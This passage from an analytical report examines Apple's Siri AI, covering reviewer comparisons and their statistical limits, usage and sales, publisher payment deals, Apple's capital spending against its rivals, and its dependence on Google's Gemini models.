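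Nearly two months after the release, Christine Persaud of BGR was less content. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) considers Siri AI an improvement on the old Siri but still clearly in a testing phase, with bugs that come and go. Intermittent bugs are especially annoying in an assistant because people have to check every result, whereas they can learn to work around a request that always fails.

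### How much the comparisons can show

Individual reviewers chose the tasks for these tests and judged the answers themselves. Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* at least gave both assistants the same questions. For its earlier comparison with Gemini, Stuff had ChatGPT write some of the questions, to test qualities such as reasoning and memory. Such questions do not test Siri AI's main advantage over a chatbot without access to the user's messages, which is that it can answer questions about them.

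Ten questions are also too few for a ranking. If two assistants each answered 80 percent of all such questions correctly, their scores on any ten would differ by two or more about 39 percent of the time by chance. A set of 125 tests, like Pogue's, is much better. At that accuracy, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way if the tests were a fair sample of what people ask. No reviewer can really ensure that, because a list of impressive things to try differs from a week of ordinary requests.

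A stronger comparison would test several assistants on the same few hundred requests, using the same made-up mailbox, calendar and photo library. Graders would score the results without knowing which assistant produced them. They would count wrong actions separately from wrong answers, because sending a message to the wrong person does more harm than misstating an actor's age. Apple used human graders in its evaluations, but compared the new models only with its old ones.

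### Security

Apple warned the EU about hijacked assistants. The same danger applies to Siri AI, which reads emails and web pages written by strangers and can send messages.

Siri AI can use only the actions that Apple and other developers have defined, which somewhat limits the damage a hijacked model could do. Some of those actions could still cause harm, such as sending a photo or a private message.

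The flaw that Selmanaj found in Private Cloud Compute did not involve tricking the assistant, and neither did the iMessage flaws that MacRumors described when Apple released iOS 27.2.1 on November 9. One of the iMessage flaws could have let an attacker join a group chat and receive its messages.

### Use and sales after the release

Apple's first financial results after the release, which it discussed with analysts on November 2, contained little evidence about Siri AI. John Ternus said people make more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day. Use appears to have grown by about two-thirds since Apple's 2024 conference, when the company reported 1.5 billion voice requests a day, but the two counts may not be comparable because people can now type to Siri as well. The newer count also includes requests from devices that cannot run Siri AI.

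Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices, so the total comes to roughly one request per device per day. A minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Apple could show more by reporting how many people use Siri AI each week or return after the first month.

The quarter's sales cannot show whether the assistant led people to buy iPhones either. The quarter ended on September 26, so it included only 13 days of Siri AI. Apple also introduced new iPhones that month, and their buyers may have wanted a better camera or just a newer phone. The October-to-December quarter will be the first full one with Siri AI, but Apple normally reports those results in late January.

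### Paying publishers for current news

A language model learns nothing after its training ends, so to answer a question about yesterday's election, Siri AI has to find recent articles and give the model the relevant parts. Publishers increasingly want payment for this use of their articles, since a reader who gets the answer from an assistant may never visit their websites.

The Wall Street Journal reported on August 12 that Apple was approaching publishers about multiyear deals worth up to nine figures. Mendes (2026), in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, adds that Apple had proposed variable payments instead of a fixed fee. By the end of November, The Information was reporting that Apple paid publishers from a revenue pool.

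In a pool, a publisher's income depends on the pool's size and the publisher's share of it. If Apple set aside $100 million and one newspaper supplied 2 percent of the material Siri used, the newspaper might get $2 million, though Apple may divide the money by some other measure. A pool would suit Apple while it does not know how often people will ask about the news, but it leaves publishers with more of the risk.

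Gemini helped Apple build models that can understand and summarize an article, but the talks show that the agreement with Google did not include a supply of news, so Apple had to arrange its own.

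## What each company gains and risks

Some commentators say the Gemini agreement gave Apple some of the best AI technology available for a tiny fraction of what its rivals spend, while others say it made Apple dependent on a competitor. Both can be true, since a supplier that charges little may still be hard to replace. Google won a prestigious customer, but it is also helping to improve the iPhone, which competes with Google's own phones and other Android phones.

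### Apple's spending and that of its rivals

Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

Apple's capital spending was about $9 billion in its latest fiscal year. Its operations generated $145.1 billion in cash (Evans, *Apple Q4 financials*, 2026), and its free cash flow, the amount left after capital spending, was $136.1 billion (MacDailyNews, *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion*, 2026).

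| Company | July to September 2026 | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Apple | about $2 billion | about $9 billion |

The rivals' full-year figures are their own forecasts for 2026, while Apple's covers the year that ended on September 26. Microsoft's quarterly figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

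By these numbers, the four rivals expect to spend about 80 times as much as Apple. Apple spent $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to iClarified, partly to expand Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Its spending then fell in the year it released Siri AI.

The comparison exaggerates Apple's savings on AI, however. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft buy many of their servers to rent to other companies, which Apple does not do. Amazon put $51.1 billion of its spending that quarter into its cloud division. Apple's rent for Google's servers also counts as an operating cost rather than capital spending, because Google buys the machines. Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, said in October 2025 that he did not expect the company to give up its "hybrid model" of owned and rented capacity, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It’s not hurting sales* (2025).

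Some of Apple's AI costs appear in its research spending and gross margin. Spending on research and development rose by about $11 billion, or 32 percent, to $45.8 billion in fiscal 2026, though the increase also paid for new phones, home devices and a touchscreen Mac. Apple expects a gross margin of 45 to 46 percent in the holiday quarter, down from about 46.9 percent in the previous quarter, excluding a one-time gain from tariff refunds. Evans attributes the expected decline to memory prices and the cost of rolling out Siri AI, but how much each contributes is unknown.

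Even with those costs, Apple's free cash flow over the 12 months to September was more than twice the $62.4 billion that its four rivals had combined. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the latest quarter. Apple returned about $102 billion to its shareholders during the fiscal year, so it could have afforded a much larger AI program but chose not to build one.

Apple is trying to benefit from AI without spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure, a strategy John Gruber called "an enormous bet on AI" in Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again*. The bet will succeed if models become a commodity, with several suppliers selling roughly interchangeable ones at low prices. In that case Tim Cook "could look like a genius", according to Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026). If OpenAI or Anthropic instead turns its models into a successful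 new kind of device, Cook may get the blame for not using Apple's money to prevent it.

Apple already spends less, but both of those outcomes are forecasts. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than 10 times as cost-efficient within a year, which gives the commodity view some support. If others manage something similar, a company that waits will pay much less for the same ability. But Meta was defending its own spending when it made that forecast. Total spending also shows no sign of falling, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

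### The argument that Apple is now dependent

The day after Apple presented Siri AI in June, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued against the arrangement in *Apple Is Handing a Lot of Power to Its Huge Rival* (2026). Olson wrote that Apple was becoming, in some respects, a "wrapper" around Google's abilities, the industry's term for a product built around another company's model. The phone can handle a request for a recipe, but if a user asks Siri for the three riskiest clauses in a 40-page contract, the answer will probably come from one of Google's data centers.

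In the full column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Olson reasons that only a handful of companies can build the best models because doing so is so difficult and expensive. Apple has built its AI around Google's models, so switching to another company's would be costly and disruptive. This gives Google bargaining power, which it could use to get better terms in its search agreement with Apple.

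Apple could easily absorb a higher price for Gemini. If Google raised the reported fee of $1 billion a year tenfold, Apple would pay about 7 percent of its free cash flow. Apple's search deal with Google involves much larger sums. At 2022 levels, each percentage point of Apple's 36 percent share of Google's revenue from Safari searches was worth about $560 million. Google could gain as much as the yearly Gemini fee by cutting Apple's share by two points, and few outsiders would connect the cut to Gemini.

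Apple also has bargaining power, which Olson's column does not consider. Google kept roughly $36 billion of its revenue from Safari searches in 2022 after paying Apple, and it would risk that income if it pushed Apple too far. Olson also writes that Apple's executives do not explain how they keep users' data from Google, although Apple had published a technical account of its safeguards the day before.

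Fast Company responds to concerns about dependence by arguing that a product can succeed without Apple making every part of it. For example, Apple buys iPhone screens from Samsung, a competitor. But a model is harder to replace than a screen, because another manufacturer can make a screen to the same specifications, whereas a new model behaves differently and Apple would have to retrain and retest everything built on it. Fast Company also mentions that Apple has designed its own mobile processors since 2010, which shows that Apple likes to control the most important parts.

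A Bloomberg article from January suggested that Android phones could gain an advantage because Google's own AI powers them directly, according to a summary by MacDailyNews (2026). Google had a lead in June, when many of the features Apple announced were already available in Gmail, Google Maps and Android, according to Gulf News. But Apple's own delays largely explain that lead. There is no public sign that Google has withheld a model from Apple, and Olson does not argue that Google would keep its best models for Android.

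Google would lose sales by withholding a new Gemini model, because it also supplies Gemini to Samsung and to any business that uses its cloud. It could more easily give Apple new models a few months late, or let Apple use them but bar it from training its own models on their outputs. Customers would see only that Siri had fallen behind. The contract may rule out such delays and restrictions.

The disagreement is about how many companies can supply a good enough model. Axios' optimistic outcome requires many, while Olson assumes there will be few. The evidence from 2025 falls in between, because Apple had a good alternative in Anthropic, but reportedly at a much higher price. A second supplier limits what Google can charge, but that limit may be well above what Apple pays now.

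### What Google gains and gives up

The fee matters little to Google. At $1 billion a year, it would cover about 0.5 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Apple's use of Google's cloud may bring in more. A large, steady customer is valuable to Google because its spending commitments are so big. At the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald.

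Apple's endorsement may be worth more to Google than its payments. Fortune (2026) notes that Google's early AI products got facts wrong and recommended glue as a pizza topping. Three years after the first of those errors, Apple publicly called Google's technology the "most capable foundation" for its models. Google can cite both that statement and Apple's use of Google TPUs to train AFM 3 when it sells AI to other businesses. Google has begun selling TPU systems, and it told investors that building inventory for those sales had reduced its third-quarter cash flow. The number of customers who have followed Apple's example is unknown, so the size of this benefit is a guess.

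Google also risks losing search revenue. People who ask Siri AI a question may not search for the answer in Safari, where Google would have shown them ads. If Google still keeps about $36 billion a year from Safari, a 3 percent drop in that revenue would cancel out the reported Gemini fee. If people mostly move factual questions to Siri, Google would have to lose more than 3 percent of searches for revenue to fall that far, because searches for products and services bring in more advertising. However, Apple would have released a better Siri with another company's model if it hadn't used Google's. If it had chosen Anthropic, Google would have lost the same searches and received no fee.

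A better assistant could also draw some Android users to the iPhone. Google would lose those users' app-store fees and some use of its own assistant, but it would still earn money when they searched in Safari. There is no good evidence yet that people are switching for this reason. iPhone revenue grew by 21 percent in fiscal 2026, but Siri AI was available for less than two weeks of that year.

Google does not get its name in Siri, and the companies say it gets no user data. Olson thinks data on Apple's customers would be Google's most valuable reward, and without it the agreement looks more like an ordinary sale of technology. If Apple has the reported right to train its own models on Gemini's outputs, Google is also helping a customer become less dependent on it, a risk that a normal cloud contract would not carry.

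### How easily Apple could leave

If the contract allows it, Apple could probably keep most of its current system running for some time without Gemini, because four of the five AFM 3 models run on Apple's own hardware. But a model that seems good in 2026 may look poor beside newer competitors by 2028, so Apple's main difficulty would be making the next generation.

If Apple moved AFM 3 Cloud Pro out of Google's data centers, it would have to rebuild the part of the security system that relies on Google's Titan chip and host software. Apple could still run the model on Nvidia processors, which other cloud companies also rent out.

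Apple would then need another source of training material for future models. It could pay another AI company, use an openly available model, or rely on its own models. But Apple has not announced that the trillion-parameter model it was reportedly developing in 2025 has replaced Google's technology. The team behind that model lost many researchers that year, and hiring one experienced executive, Amar Subramanya, does not make up for their departure.

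Apple could stop using Gemini and still depend on Google for computing power, because it was already renting Google's TPUs to train models before the Gemini agreement. Apple does have its own server chips, and in late 2025 it began shipping AI servers from a Houston factory ahead of schedule, according to iClarified. Those servers suit Private Cloud Compute, where they answer users' requests, but training a leading model takes much more computing power.

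Apple's capital spending does not suggest that it is preparing to replace that capacity soon. It spent $6.8 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, 28 percent less than in the same months a year earlier, according to its filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator. That total also covers stores, offices and manufacturing equipment.

Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that intangible assets rose from $11.1 billion in September 2025 to $20.3 billion in June 2026. This category includes licenses and patents as well as technology from acquisitions, so the increase alone does not show that Apple has been buying AI companies.

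John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive on September 1, has given investors little indication of his plans for Google. In the results Apple (2026) published on November 2, he praised "the all-new Siri AI" as part of the holiday lineup and did not mention Google. MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026) reports that his first earnings call also covered Siri AI, along with phone sales and memory costs. MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus criticized for delivering scripted first earnings call* (2026) reports that at least one observer complained the call revealed little about his thinking.

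If Apple leaves, it will probably do so in stages. The small models are the easiest to replace, because they cost the least to train and several openly available models of similar size could help. Apple would likely replace Cloud Pro last, because it handles the hardest requests and Apple has the least experience building such a model alone.
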